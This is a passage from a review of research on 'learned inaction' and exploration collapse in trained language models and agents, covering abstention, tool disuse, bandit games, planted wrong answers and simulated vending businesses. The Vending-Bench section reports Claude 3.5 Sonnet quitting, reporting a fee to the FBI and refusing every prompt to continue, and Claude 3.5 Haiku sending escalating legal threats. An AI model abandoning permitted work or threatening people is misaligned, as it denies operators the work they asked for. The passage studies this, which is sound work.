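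That looks like an extreme case of learned inaction, but ordinary fine-tuning to give the correct answers also cut the score, to 16.3 percent, without any abstaining. So the R-Tuning model may have lost much of its ability to answer correctly, as well as abstaining more often. The model trained with TruthRL got 84.6 percent right.

There is therefore strong evidence for abstention collapse in one setting but little outside it. All the full-model runs used the same model family and short factual questions, in a mix chosen so that answering all of them loses points. None of the runs allowed the model to refuse in its own words.

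It may not be unusual, though, for a model to lose more points on wrong answers than it earns on right ones. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 knowledge test with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, on which at least 33 of the more than 36 public models scored below zero. They also report that KARL, another training method, ran into what its developers called an "abstention trap".

### Agents that stop calling tools

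An agent that works over several turns can also do less by taking fewer steps before it answers. It might stop using a search engine, a calculator or a tool for enlarging part of an image. Answering at once is then the default that takes the fewest steps, but it is not strictly an idle action, because the agent still gives an answer, which can be wrong.

In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained a vision model to answer questions about the positions of objects in three-dimensional space. The model could zoom in on parts of a picture, and did so on about 20 percent of attempts early in training but only about 2 percent by step 80. Its accuracy rose to 59.2 percent over the same run.

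The training did not penalize attempts that exceeded the turn limit, so such a penalty was not the cause. Kim and colleagues suspect that direct answers are easier to reinforce because they are shorter and vary less.

This disuse was probably justified. A copy that was never allowed to zoom reached 58.1 percent, 1.1 points lower, and rewarding the model for zooming kept tool use high but brought only marginal gains. Kim and colleagues interpret the 1.1-point gap as a sign that early zooming helped the model learn but was not needed later, though the gap is small enough that differences between training runs could also explain it. Adding a reward for entropy gave the best results, although tool use declined there as well.

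Even when a model has good reason to rarely use an action, it can be slow to adapt if the task changes. If the model zooms on 2 percent of attempts, 85 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no zooming, so it would be slow to discover that zooming had become useful.

Tools clearly matter for some tasks. In *PyVision-RL*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the same decline "interaction collapse" and say that earlier projects had observed it. They argue that the training incentives cause it. Their model can write and run code to inspect an image, and a correct answer earns 1 point plus 0.1 for each tool call. Wrong answers get no bonus, so the model isn't rewarded for tool calls that don't lead to a correct answer.

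With this reward, the number of tool calls rose throughout training. The model scored 88.7 percent on V*, a test that requires finding small details in large images, compared with 78.5 percent for the model it was built on. An agent that stopped inspecting images on such a task could lose a lot of accuracy. But the comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the bonus.

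Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the bonus can also discourage shorter solutions that are just as correct. If one correct attempt uses one call and another uses five, they score 1.1 and 1.5 points. The shorter attempt falls below the group average of 1.3, so training discourages it. The team reduces this problem by choosing which groups of attempts to train on.

### Partners that stop contributing

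*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest case to idling. It studies ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and the other carries out the steps. After training, the second agent often returned a blank or just repeated what the planner had written.

Laziness was measured by hiding one agent's turn from the model and recording how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, hiding either agent's turn changed the predictions substantially. After training, hiding the second agent's turns changed them much less.

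Both agents had the same weights and differed only in their instructions. Sharing weights had helped reduce laziness in the fetching task of Sunehag and colleagues, but did not prevent laziness here.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a formula that divides each attempt's update by its number of turns. If two attempts succeed, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn of the shorter attempt gets twice the weight. Attempts with blank turns tended to be shorter, so their turns would get more weight.

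This argument is incomplete, however. The paper claims that the formula also favours short attempts when both fail, but dividing by fewer turns penalises short failures more than long ones. If short and long attempts at a question succeed equally often, this penalty cancels the advantage of short successes on average. Something else must contribute, and removing the division reduced the laziness without eliminating it.

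A blank turn is an idle action, so one agent is inactive while the pair as a whole keeps working. It is harder to show that contributing would have helped, because the system's score on a standard test of 500 problems barely changed. It solved 75.0 percent before training and 74.4 percent afterwards, or three fewer problems.

Telling the agents not to give trivial replies raised the score to 75.6 percent. A new training method that also rewarded influential steps and let the second agent discard its earlier work and start again reached 78.4 percent. That gain of 20 problems suggests that a more active partner helps, but the method changed several things at once, so activity alone may not explain the gain.

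### Narrower actions and broken ones

Some agents keep acting but try a narrower range of actions. Zhang and Zhang (2026) call this "exploration contraction" in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*. They trained models to do simulated household chores and online shopping, either writing out their reasoning before each action or acting directly. Writing out the reasoning made actions more predictable, because once the text ends with a plan to open the fridge, the next command is almost certain.

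An agent whose actions are predictable from its written reasoning does not necessarily explore less. If it reasons its way to the left door half the time and to the right door the other half, each choice is certain once the reasoning is written, but the agent still tries both doors. The success rates are better evidence. With GRPO, the smaller model completed 72.8 percent of chores when it reasoned first and 83.6 percent when it acted directly. With PPO, reasoning helped slightly, raising the rate from 61.4 to 64.6 percent.

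Zhang and Zhang trained an agent in two stages. In the first, the agent acts and then explains its choice, and in the second it reasons before acting. This raised the smaller model's success rate on chores from 73 to 83 percent; without the first stage, the rate was 73 percent. They were trying to prevent the agent from repeating a narrow set of actions, which is a form of exploration collapse but not learned inaction.

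Other training failures leave the amount of activity unchanged but make it less useful. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a small model that learned to use tools for mathematics. Its accuracy improved at first, then fell below that of a reference model without tools. It kept calling tools about as often, but more of the calls failed, and it made more calls in wrong attempts than in right ones. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), training made the special tokens that structure a tool call too likely, which disrupted the calls. Alternating reinforcement learning with training on examples made the process more stable.

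Training over several turns does not generally make agents give up either. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) attributes most of the benefit to better execution of long tasks and better recovery from errors, with no consistent improvement in single steps. The advantage over the untrained model could shrink or reverse when the agent was allowed fewer interactions. These agents had learned to keep going after a mistake, which helped only if they had enough turns.

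## Language models choosing over many rounds without retraining

Like the maze agent in the opening section, a language model with fixed weights can learn from a record of its results in its prompt. In a typical experiment, a program sends the model the rules of a game and asks for a choice. The program then draws a payoff, adds a line such as "Round 1: bet, lost 50 cents", and sends the whole text again for round 2. Each new line can change the model's next choice. Nobody wrote the learning rule that the model follows, so experimenters have to infer it from the choices.

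The hot stove effect would predict that models with an unlucky start bet less than models with a lucky start, even hundreds of rounds later, because each round they sit out adds only a line with a payoff of zero to the prompt. The gap should close if the prompt also lists what the bet would have paid in those rounds. But the prompt shows how few bets the model has made, so a model that took this into account could avoid the effect.

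### Options that models stopped trying

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues had GPT-4 and two older or smaller models choose repeatedly among five buttons. One button paid a point 60 percent of the time and each of the others 40 percent, and the model saw only the payoff of the button it chose. GPT-4 played 20 runs of 500 rounds with the simplest prompt, which listed the past rounds and told it to pick a button without explaining its choice. In more than 60 percent of these runs, it never chose the best button again after the early rounds.

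The greedy rule never chose the best button in the second half of 48 percent of its 100-round runs. GPT-4 failed in this way about as often, in five runs out of ten. UCB, a standard algorithm, did so in 2 percent of runs. Like the optimistic shoppers of Banihashem and colleagues, it values each option at the top of its plausible range.

With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 chose the button with the best average so far in only 52 percent of rounds, so it was not simply following the greedy rule. When the prompt gave each button's average instead of a list of rounds, that share rose to 99 percent, but GPT-4 still abandoned the best button in six runs out of ten. A hint about the need to explore did not help by itself either.

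The only combination that worked was GPT-4 with a prompt that gave the hint and the averages and had it reason step by step before choosing. None of its ten runs failed, and very few failed in a larger test with 40 runs of 200 rounds. The same prompt failed without the averages. A few other prompts caused the opposite problem, where the model kept trying all the buttons about equally often and never settled on the better ones.

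In 2025, Schmied and colleagues at JKU Linz and Google DeepMind studied why such failures occur in Google's Gemma 2 models. According to The Decoder's *Large language models often struggle with decision-making*, the larger models tried only about 65 percent of the options in a ten-option task, and 25 percent if they did not reason in writing first. With 20 options, the models usually stopped trying new ones after about ten of the 50 rounds.

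The smallest model instead mostly chose whichever action appeared most often in its history, whether or not that action had been rewarded. Such a model could keep sitting out simply because it had sat out in most earlier rounds. Its behavior would look like the bettor's, but it could have started without a bad result.

The models also often failed to act on their own reasoning. They correctly worked out the best action 87 percent of the time, but in 58 percent of those cases they chose a different one. They therefore identified and took the best action in only about 37 percent of all cases. The simplest remedy, making the model try every action once at the start, brought performance close to the best possible.

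In all these tasks, every option was a gamble. The models showed exploration collapse, but they had no way to do nothing.

### Newer models and misleading labels

Newer models can do well on a simpler task. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three options worth 75, 50 and 25 points on average. Scores ranged from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the options had meaningless names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15, the same as a version of UCB. Qwen3-32B did about as well, but OLMo-3.1-32B did worse, scoring between 0.29 and 0.47.

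These scores come from a version in which each option gave the same reward every time. One try was enough to learn an option's value, so an unlucky start could not mislead a model. The prompt also supplied the averages, as had the only prompt that worked for GPT-4. The results are therefore weak evidence that newer models would pass the 2024 test.

Meaningful option names could stop exploration altogether. In a task about recommending clothes, Austin and colleagues labelled the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest". OLMo scored 1.00, meaning it chose the worst option in practically every round. That option reliably gave 25 points, so OLMo had no losses, and nothing in its record indicated that another option gave 75. Gemini was much harder to mislead, but it scored 0.56 when the clothes had realistic descriptions that pointed to the wrong choice.

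When all three options lost points, the models explored substantially more than when all three gained points, and the labels had much less influence. Austin and colleagues suggest that models compare payoffs with a scale learned from their training text. The models responded to losses by trying other gambles, but no option paid exactly zero, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would choose such an option over another gamble.

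### Staying after a loss

If losses drive models away from an option, models should tend to avoid an option right after losing on it. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*, measured this with a game about two planets. In each of 250 rounds, the model chose a planet and won or lost 100 coins. At first, one planet won 80 percent of the time and the other won 20 percent. Later, the odds became even or reversed. Models were told that the odds might change, but not when.

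Each model played 200 runs with the changes in a fixed order and 200 in a random order. All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93 percent of the time. The fixed order gave these results, with a human group for reference:

| Player | Switched after a loss | Rounds spent on the old favourite after a reversal | Wins in 250 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 19.6 | 84 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 24% | 7.2 | 126 |
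| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 7.3 | 120 |
| Humans | 50% | 2.9 | 137 |

A low rate of switching after a loss can be reasonable. A player who is 90 percent sure of being on the better planet should still be 69 percent sure after one loss. After a second loss in a row, that falls to 36 percent, and the player should switch. The time the models spent on the wrong planet is better evidence that they switched too little. No set of odds lasted more than 16 rounds, so DeepSeek often kept choosing the same planet until the odds had changed again. It won far fewer than the 125 rounds that a coin toss would win on average.

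In the random order, the models stayed even longer with the old favourite, although they also won more. Part of the longer staying may be due to how the paper measures perseverance. When the odds go from favouring one planet to even and back again, a player is right to stay on that planet throughout, but the paper counts this as perseverance. With the random order as described, about a quarter of the changes included in the measure would be of this kind.

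Wang and colleagues also fitted the learning rule from the opening section to the choices, with separate step sizes for wins and losses. For DeepSeek in the fixed order, the step sizes were about 0.42 for wins and 0.03 for losses. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, a single win raises the planet's estimate from 0 to 0.42, and it takes about 14 losses in a row to bring it back to 0. Gemini's two step sizes were almost equal, at about 0.25 each. In this fit, its persistence came from nearly always choosing the planet with the higher estimate, even when the difference was small.

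This is evidence against withdrawal after losses, because the hot stove effect requires a learner to leave an option after bad results, and these models stayed too long. They are more likely to persist with a failing option than to drop a good one after an unlucky round.

There are two reasons for caution. The models had to answer with a single letter, and written reasoning made a large difference in the earlier experiments. Also, a player who left one planet had to gamble on the other, so switching could not avoid the risk of loss. If a model of this kind did start declining to gamble, the same persistence might keep it declining.

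### A safe option beside a risky one

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) included an idle action, an option that always gave 0 points. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash made 100 choices between this option and a risky one. In one task, the risky option gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average of −0.1. In another, it lost 1 point 90% of the time and gave 10 points otherwise, for an average of +0.1.

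The models chose the losing gamble in 74 to 90 percent of rounds and the winning one in only 14 to 49 percent, depending on the model and how its history was presented. People made the same two mistakes, choosing the losing gamble in 71 percent of rounds and the winning one in 28 percent.

The second result looks like learned inaction, but missing evidence could not have caused it, because the players saw both options' payoffs after every round. The gamble's advantage was also very hard to detect. Even over 100 rounds, its average payoff would be above zero only about 55 percent of the time.

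Across the tasks, between 78 and 91 percent of the models' choices matched the simple rule of taking whichever option gave the better result in the previous round. After a loss of 10 points, the models usually avoided the gamble in the next round, but this reaction had almost disappeared by the round after that.

The same rule would do much worse if the players saw only the payoff of the option they chose. A player who compared the last payoff seen from each option would leave the gamble after its first loss and never return. Suppose a gamble wins 1 point 95 percent of the time and loses 10 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.45 points per round. The player would have a more than 99 percent chance of abandoning it within 100 rounds. A habit that causes one round of avoidance when the prompt shows both payoffs could therefore cause permanent inaction when it shows only one.

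Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, also showed their models the payoffs of both options. They found that models tend to judge a slot machine by how often it beat the machine it was paired with, and carry that judgment over to new pairings. In one task, when the prompt spelled out the comparisons, the models chose the machine with the better record against its old partner 72 percent of the time. A player who cared only about payoffs would have done so half the time. A model might therefore undervalue a profitable option that it had always seen next to a better one.

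In *Memory and Generative AI* (Zheng, 2025), eight GPT models, up to GPT-5, chose between a safe bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either +$10 or −$10. A good stock paid +$10 three times in four, and a bad one did so one time in four. Each game lasted six rounds, and the model saw the stock's payoff whichever asset it bought.

Buying the bond is often the right choice in this game. The stock is worth more than $3 on average only if the chance that it is good exceeds 80 percent. An investor who starts from even odds should put that chance at 75 percent after one good payoff and 90 percent after two, and so should begin with the bond. Since the investor sees the stock's payoff even when holding the bond, the hot stove effect cannot arise, and a model that stays with the bond after a bad start is justified.

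The experiment also showed that a model can be reluctant to take a risk for reasons unrelated to its results in the game. Before each choice, the models saw a picture that the instructions described as unrelated to the investment. They were 17.7 percent more likely to buy the stock after the most cheerful pictures than after the gloomiest, although the pictures had little effect on their stated estimates of whether the stock was good. Zheng also trained copies of GPT-4o mini on invented restaurant reviews. Those trained on positive reviews bought the stock 49 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for those trained on negative reviews.

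### Betting on after losses

Gamblers who chase losses bet more to win back what they have lost, which is the opposite of withdrawing. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025) looked for this behavior in six models playing a simulated slot machine. The model started each game with $100. Each bet had a 30 percent chance of paying back three times the stake, so the average loss was 10 percent of the stake. The model could end the game at any point, and the best policy was to stop immediately.

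With a fixed stake of $10, the models bet again after their first loss in 68 to 94 percent of games. They seldom went bankrupt, because the stakes were small and they usually stopped within a few rounds. When they could choose any stake from $5 to $100, between 5 and 72 percent of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model.

Lee and colleagues then gave one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, more freedom in stages. With a fixed stake of $70, it bet again after a first loss 18 percent of the time and went bankrupt in 2 percent of games. When it could choose its stake each round, up to $70, it always bet again after a first loss and went bankrupt in 85 percent of games. Three other models showed a similar contrast under a prompt that encouraged them to set goals and win as much as possible. After a first loss at a fixed $70, they bet again in 0, 37 and 57 percent of games, compared with 98 to 100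 percent when they could choose the stake.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from being able to choose a new stake after a loss. But the difference between fixed and chosen stakes may have as much to do with how long a model can keep playing as with any urge to recover losses. After a player loses $70 of its $100, the fixed rule for LLaMA puts the remaining $30 on the next bet, while a player who can choose the stake can continue with $5. When LLaMA could choose, it made about 16 bets averaging $31, and bets of that number and size lose $49 on average, about half of its starting money.

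The evidence that the models raised their bets after losing is also weaker than it looks. When they could choose their stakes, the share of the balance they bet rose by 58 percent after a single loss. But a loss shrinks the balance, so the share rises even if the stake stays the same, and the measure counts any fall in the share as zero. The models' explanations give some further support, since five of the six wrote more about recovering losses when they could choose their stakes.

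The models kept playing a losing game, and their main error was to act when they should have done nothing. When told explicitly that stopping at once was best, LLaMA still went bankrupt in 47 percent of games with a free stake, down from 82 percent without that statement.

That doesn't show how the models would handle a profitable bet. When a model stopped, it was right to stop, whether it had worked out the odds or was only reacting to a loss. Stopping also ended the game, so nobody could see whether the model would have started betting again.

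### A test that would settle the question

Each of these experiments lacks something that a test of learned inaction needs:

| Experiment | Idle option | Average value of the risky option | Payoff of the option not chosen | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | none | 0.4 or 0.6 | hidden | 100 to 500 |
| Wang and colleagues | none | changes during the game | hidden | 250 |
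| Horowitz and Plonsky | pays 0 | −0.1 or +0.1 | visible | 100 |
| Zheng | pays $3 | +$5 or −$5 | visible | 6 |
| Lee and colleagues | stopping, which is final | −10% of the stake | hidden | until the model stops or is bankrupt |

The missing experiment would have the model choose over many rounds between an idle option, which costs nothing and which it can leave at any time, and a risky option with a positive average payoff. The model would get feedback only on the option it chose. The even-money bet from the section on dropped options would work, with its good version (60 percent wins) and its bad version (40 percent wins). In the prompt, experimenters would tell the model that the two versions are equally likely and that the game lasts 200 rounds, and they would use neutral names for the options.

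The experimenters would always use the good version, but make the first three bets lose in half of the runs and win in the other half. By the earlier calculation, a sensible learner with 200 rounds should accept a net loss of about 7 before quitting, so three losses would not justify giving up. If models that started with losses were still betting much less in the last hundred rounds than those that started with wins, they would have withdrawn too early.

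In a second set of runs, the model would see the result of the bet even when it sits out. If the effect of the bad start faded in these runs but lasted in the first set, missing evidence would be the cause. If the effect lasted in both sets, the model would be ignoring evidence it had.

A third set would test whether a model sits out simply because it has done so before. The game would begin with 20 rounds in which the bet is unavailable, so the record would contain idle rounds but no losses. A model that kept sitting out once betting opened would be copying its own history rather than reacting to bad luck with its first bets.

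## Language-model agents on long tasks after repeated failure

A model in a betting game only has to name its choice, while an agent on a long task may write code, send emails and place orders over hundreds of steps, and may keep notes for later. The agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to luck, such as a broken tool or a misread message.

Suppose an agent has to book a flight and the booking service returns an error. The error stays in the prompt, and since language models tend to continue a text as it began, a page of failed calls may lead to more failed calls. If the agent keeps notes, it may write that the booking service does not work. Any later run that starts from this note will avoid the service, even if the outage lasted only ten minutes. The agent may also be allowed to report the task as impossible, which ends the run before the agent can find new evidence.

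Giving up is sometimes right. Suppose the agent thinks that a task has an 80 percent chance of being solvable, and that each new approach to a solvable task works 30 percent of the time. An attempt costs 1 point and a success earns 20. After $n$ failures, the chance that the task is solvable has fallen to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.7^n}{0.8\times0.7^n+0.2}.$$

Another attempt is worthwhile as long as this chance is above one in six (about 17 percent). The chance is 19 percent after eight failures and 14 percent after nine, so the agent should stop after nine failed approaches.

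This calculation assumes that each attempt is a new approach. If the agent makes the same failing call nine times, it has tested only one approach, and the chance that the task is solvable is still 74 percent. Repeating a failed call therefore makes giving up seem justified long before the agent has tried enough approaches.

### Wrong answers left in the prompt

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contextual Drag* that a wrong answer in the prompt made models more likely to give similar answers, instead of steering them away from it. They gave 11 models problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. Each problem came with a wrong solution, which the models were told to check before writing their own.

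On 60 problems from mathematics contests, the small open model GPT-OSS-20B solved 51 percent with a clean prompt and 18 percent when the prompt included a wrong solution. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family, fell from 60 to 47 percent. GPT-5 fell from 86 to 83 percent and Gemini 3 Pro from 96 to 94, but with so few problems these last two differences could be chance.

Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. To find out what carried over, Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Each answer corresponds to a tree of operations, so they could count the edits needed to turn one answer into another. Answers given after a wrong attempt were closer to it than answers given without one, and even models warned about the attempt tended to reuse part of its structure.

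When GPT-OSS-20B revised its previous attempt over several rounds, its accuracy gradually fell. But a majority vote among independent attempts by the same model became more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong answers in the conversation cut the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38 percent in mathematics and 40 percent in coding. Each figure combines tests in which the user suggested the wrong answer with tests in which it appeared as the model's own earlier reply. The coding test used 50 problems that each model had failed on its first try, so the 40 percent figure applies to problems the model already found hard.

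Repeating the planted error lowered accuracy further. In three small models, one copy lowered accuracy by 10 to 42 percent, and five copies lowered it by 24 to 62 percent. On science questions with four options, Nam and colleagues also counted how many of the models' wrong answers matched the planted one. A model that ignored the planted error would match it in about a third of its wrong answers. For Gemma 2 2B, 45 percent of wrong answers matched after two copies, 94 percent after five and 98 percent after ten. Models could fail this way even on questions that they reliably solved without the planted error.

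This is exploration collapse inside a single prompt, but it is not learned inaction, because the models kept answering. The user in these conversations also repeats the question without saying that anything was wrong, so the model has no bad result to learn from. An error message from a tool is clearer feedback, but the warnings in Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggest that feedback may not be enough.

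A correct answer can have the same narrowing effect. Nam and colleagues showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 a working program, presented as its own reply in five earlier turns. On three of five problems, the model then wrote the same program in all 50 samples. With a clean prompt, it had written 13, 3 and 27 different programs for those problems.

### Notes written after each attempt

Li and colleagues' maze agent, which kept notes, also settled on something that had already worked and never found the 80-point room. No failure had driven it away from that room, and it never stopped acting. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to the notes, which describe what happened and how to do better but don't record what the agent has yet to try.

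In the text-adventure games, the agent had 50 attempts of 120 steps each. Notes raised its average score over the last five attempts from 40 to 60 in Zork1, from 17 to 30 in Deephome and from 70 to 144 in Detective. In Deephome, the agent with notes levelled off at 30 to 40 points, but Li and colleagues' agent, which keeps a map of tried and untried goals, went from 33 to 71 points after it added the goal of restoring the city's power. In Pentari, the mapping agent's average rose from 28 to 43 after it added the goal of opening a chest, which it had come across before but never deliberately opened.

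Their results on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on realistic websites, come closer to showing that notes can do harm. The agent tried each task five times, and the scores below are averages over the last three tries:

| Website | No memory | Notes | Full transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 34.7 | 34.1 | 39.1 |
| Reddit | 45.7 | 36.2 | 53.8 |
| GitLab | 36.3 | 50.8 | 53.9 |
| Content management | 44.8 | 46.7 | 53.2 |
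| Map | 56.3 | 54.2 | 55.2 |

On the Reddit tasks, an agent with notes scored 9.5 points lower than one with no memory, while an agent with transcripts of its earlier tries scored 8.1 points higher. The transcripts also contained the failures, so having failures in the prompt cannot by itself explain the loss. Turning them into short lessons seems to have caused it. The lessons could have wrongly ruled out a whole class of actions or sent the agent back to a wrong method, and success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. The losses on the shopping and map sites are small enough to be due to chance. Notes beat transcripts in all nine text-adventure games, so they are not worse in general.

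### When a tool stops working

In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested agents that received an explicit error but still had another way to finish the task. Each agent had to answer 830 questions by finding and calling the right database-query functions among 4,450. Every question had at least two separate solutions. The test could disable the first function the agent tried and return a message with instructions to use a different one.

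GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5 to 38.4 percent when this happened, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 71.4 to 41.1 percent. Across five models, the relative loss was between 36.5 and 44.9 percent. These are all older models, and none in the main results reason at length before acting, so the rates may be quite different today.

Most of the trouble was in the search, and the loss does not show that the agents gave up. When the prompt listed just the three functions needed for the two solutions, Qwen 2.5 lost only a little accuracy after an error. If the error itself had made it stop, it should have stopped there too. In 53 to 66 percent of failed runs, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. In another 6 to 14 percent, the agent tried the right function but gave up before using it correctly.

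Wang and colleagues also made some tasks impossible by offering only irrelevant functions. Llama 3.3 was much more likely to give up before its turns ran out, while Qwen 2.5 generally kept going. On the solvable questions with a disabled function, Llama scored 38.9 percent and Qwen 35.3 percent, so Llama's tendency to stop early did not visibly hurt its score.

### Businesses that agents abandoned

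The best evidence of agents stopping comes from a simulated business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent $500 and a vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The agent had to order stock by email, have it loaded into the machine and set prices. It could also wait for the next day, which is close to an idle action because the agent knows what it costs. Each model played five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

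| Player | Average days until sales stopped | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | 86 | 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 44% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 13% |
| Human (one run) | 67 | 100% |

These figures exaggerate how often agents gave up. Six of the nine models had at least one run in which they sold nothing, so some never got started. Sales can also stop while an agent is still active. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages writing its commands as ordinary text instead of calling the tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had kept its money, and emailed the supplier increasingly extreme legal threats every day.

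Some agents quit, usually after the same mistake. The agent ordered stock, assumed on the morning of the delivery date that the goods had arrived, and got an error when it tried to fill the machine. The goods came later that day. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded by declaring the business closed. It reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime, then refused every prompt to carry on, though it still had $476. Its average final worth over five runs was $2,218, so it could have made much more money by continuing.

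This comes close to learned inaction, because the agent stopped after its own failures while it still had the tools and money for a profitable business. A run by Gemini 2.0 Flash shows that an agent can keep the ability to trade after quitting. At message 245, Gemini declared that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on an email, tried again to restock and made some sales. Unlike the bettor, it could receive new information while idle.

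These are individual runs, however, and Backlund and Petersson did not control which ones began with a failed delivery, so we can't tell how much such a failure raised the chance of quitting.

The researchers checked whether agents stopped because their memory was full. The prompt held only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of the run. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after the run reached this limit, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. Written lessons are unlikely to have caused Sonnet to stop, since it wrote long daily summaries but never read them back. Repetition may explain why it kept refusing. After dozens of refusals, the prompt would have been mostly refusals, and the experiments with planted answers suggest that this makes another refusal more likely.

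When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, the model no longer lost money by idling, but it sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later extended it to a simulated year in Vending-Bench 2. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a larger business with 20 machines and a shared warehouse. Each of five models played three 180-day runs, starting with 40,000 yuan. The study compared them with a simple program that followed fixed restocking rules.

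| Player | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Tool calls per day | Average share of shelf space filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 22 | 89% |
| Fixed rules | 211 | 9 | 65% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 4 | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 12 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 6 | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 3 | 42% |

All 15 runs by the models ended with more money than they started with. In 13 of them, growth was slower in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45, which could be a sign of withdrawal. But conditions also differed in the later period, and DeepSeek's gross profit rose between the two periods, though higher warehouse and visiting costs cancelled most of the gain.

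Claude Sonnet 5.5 is the most likely case of too little activity. Its machines were completely empty on 25 percent of machine-days, although it had suitable products in the warehouse. Each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan, so it may have limited visits to save money. However, it lost only 0.16 percent of its stock to expiry and disposal, the lowest rate of any player, so it had few such losses to react to. Poor scheduling would explain the empty machines just as well.

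AutoVend's agents were much less likely to make the mistake that had derailed the earlier ones, because their instructions say that goods in transit cannot go on the shelves and a daily report lists what has arrived. Their results therefore do not establish that newer models no longer abandon their businesses. When the agents did run short of stock, they could recover. On day 170 of one run, the simulator rejected all 49 of Kimi K3's restocking requests because the warehouse lacked those products. Kimi ended the day and waited for a delivery, which is what the agents in Vending-Bench should have done.

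### Refusals attributed to "learned incapacity"

Models also decline tasks for reasons unrelated to failure. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (Lee, 2025) describes a model that readily analysed other companies but declined to assess its own provider. Lee calls this "learned incapacity", by analogy with learned helplessness, and links it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers.

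Lee's evidence is one 86-turn conversation with one unnamed model. The model had the general skill to do such an analysis, since it gave a detailed assessment of the Korean market for recruitment software in the same conversation. But the refusals depended on the topic, and Lee does not show that they followed failed attempts to answer. A developer's instructions or training policy could produce the same pattern. Lee acknowledges that safety or liability concerns might be behind it and makes no claim about the cause.

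The refusals would not be learned inaction even if training had penalised answers about the provider, because declining would then be the best policy under the training reward. Learned inaction requires that acting would have earned more reward. The term would fit if the refusals had spread to questions the model would have been rewarded for answering.

Lee also proposes a formula for the tendency to refuse,

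$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(A-C)}},$$

where $A$ is the pressure from policies, $C$ is the model's competence and $\beta$ sets how sharply the tendency responds to the gap. Lee infers both quantities from the conversation itself. If a refusal counts as a sign of high pressure, the pressure cannot also explain the refusal.

The model's statements about itself are weak evidence. When the user pointed out that it treated its provider differently, it agreed that this was an obvious inconsistency, but models often agree with users. In Nam and colleagues' test on controversial claims, models abandoned their usual position in 18 percent of responses when the user took the opposite side, compared with less than 5 percent otherwise. A better check would be to ask about the provider in the first message of a new conversation, because a refusal there could not be a reaction to earlier failures.

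### Carrying on too long

Several of the mistakes Shi and colleagues describe in AutoVend involve too much persistence. Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times between days 136 and 169, although some of the products had no sales in that period. It ordered 80 more units of one of these unsold products when it already had more than 2,100 in the warehouse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash paid 35 yuan to visit a machine that had earned about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit, and added four items.

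GLM-5.3-Flash corrected a mistake but later repeated it. On day 163, it requested four units of a product for each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units in total. After the simulator rejected the requests, it sent the three units to one machine. Five days later, it made the same four impossible requests. The failure had too little effect on its later behavior, unlike an overgeneral note, which would have stopped it from trying again at all. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and don't report how common they are.

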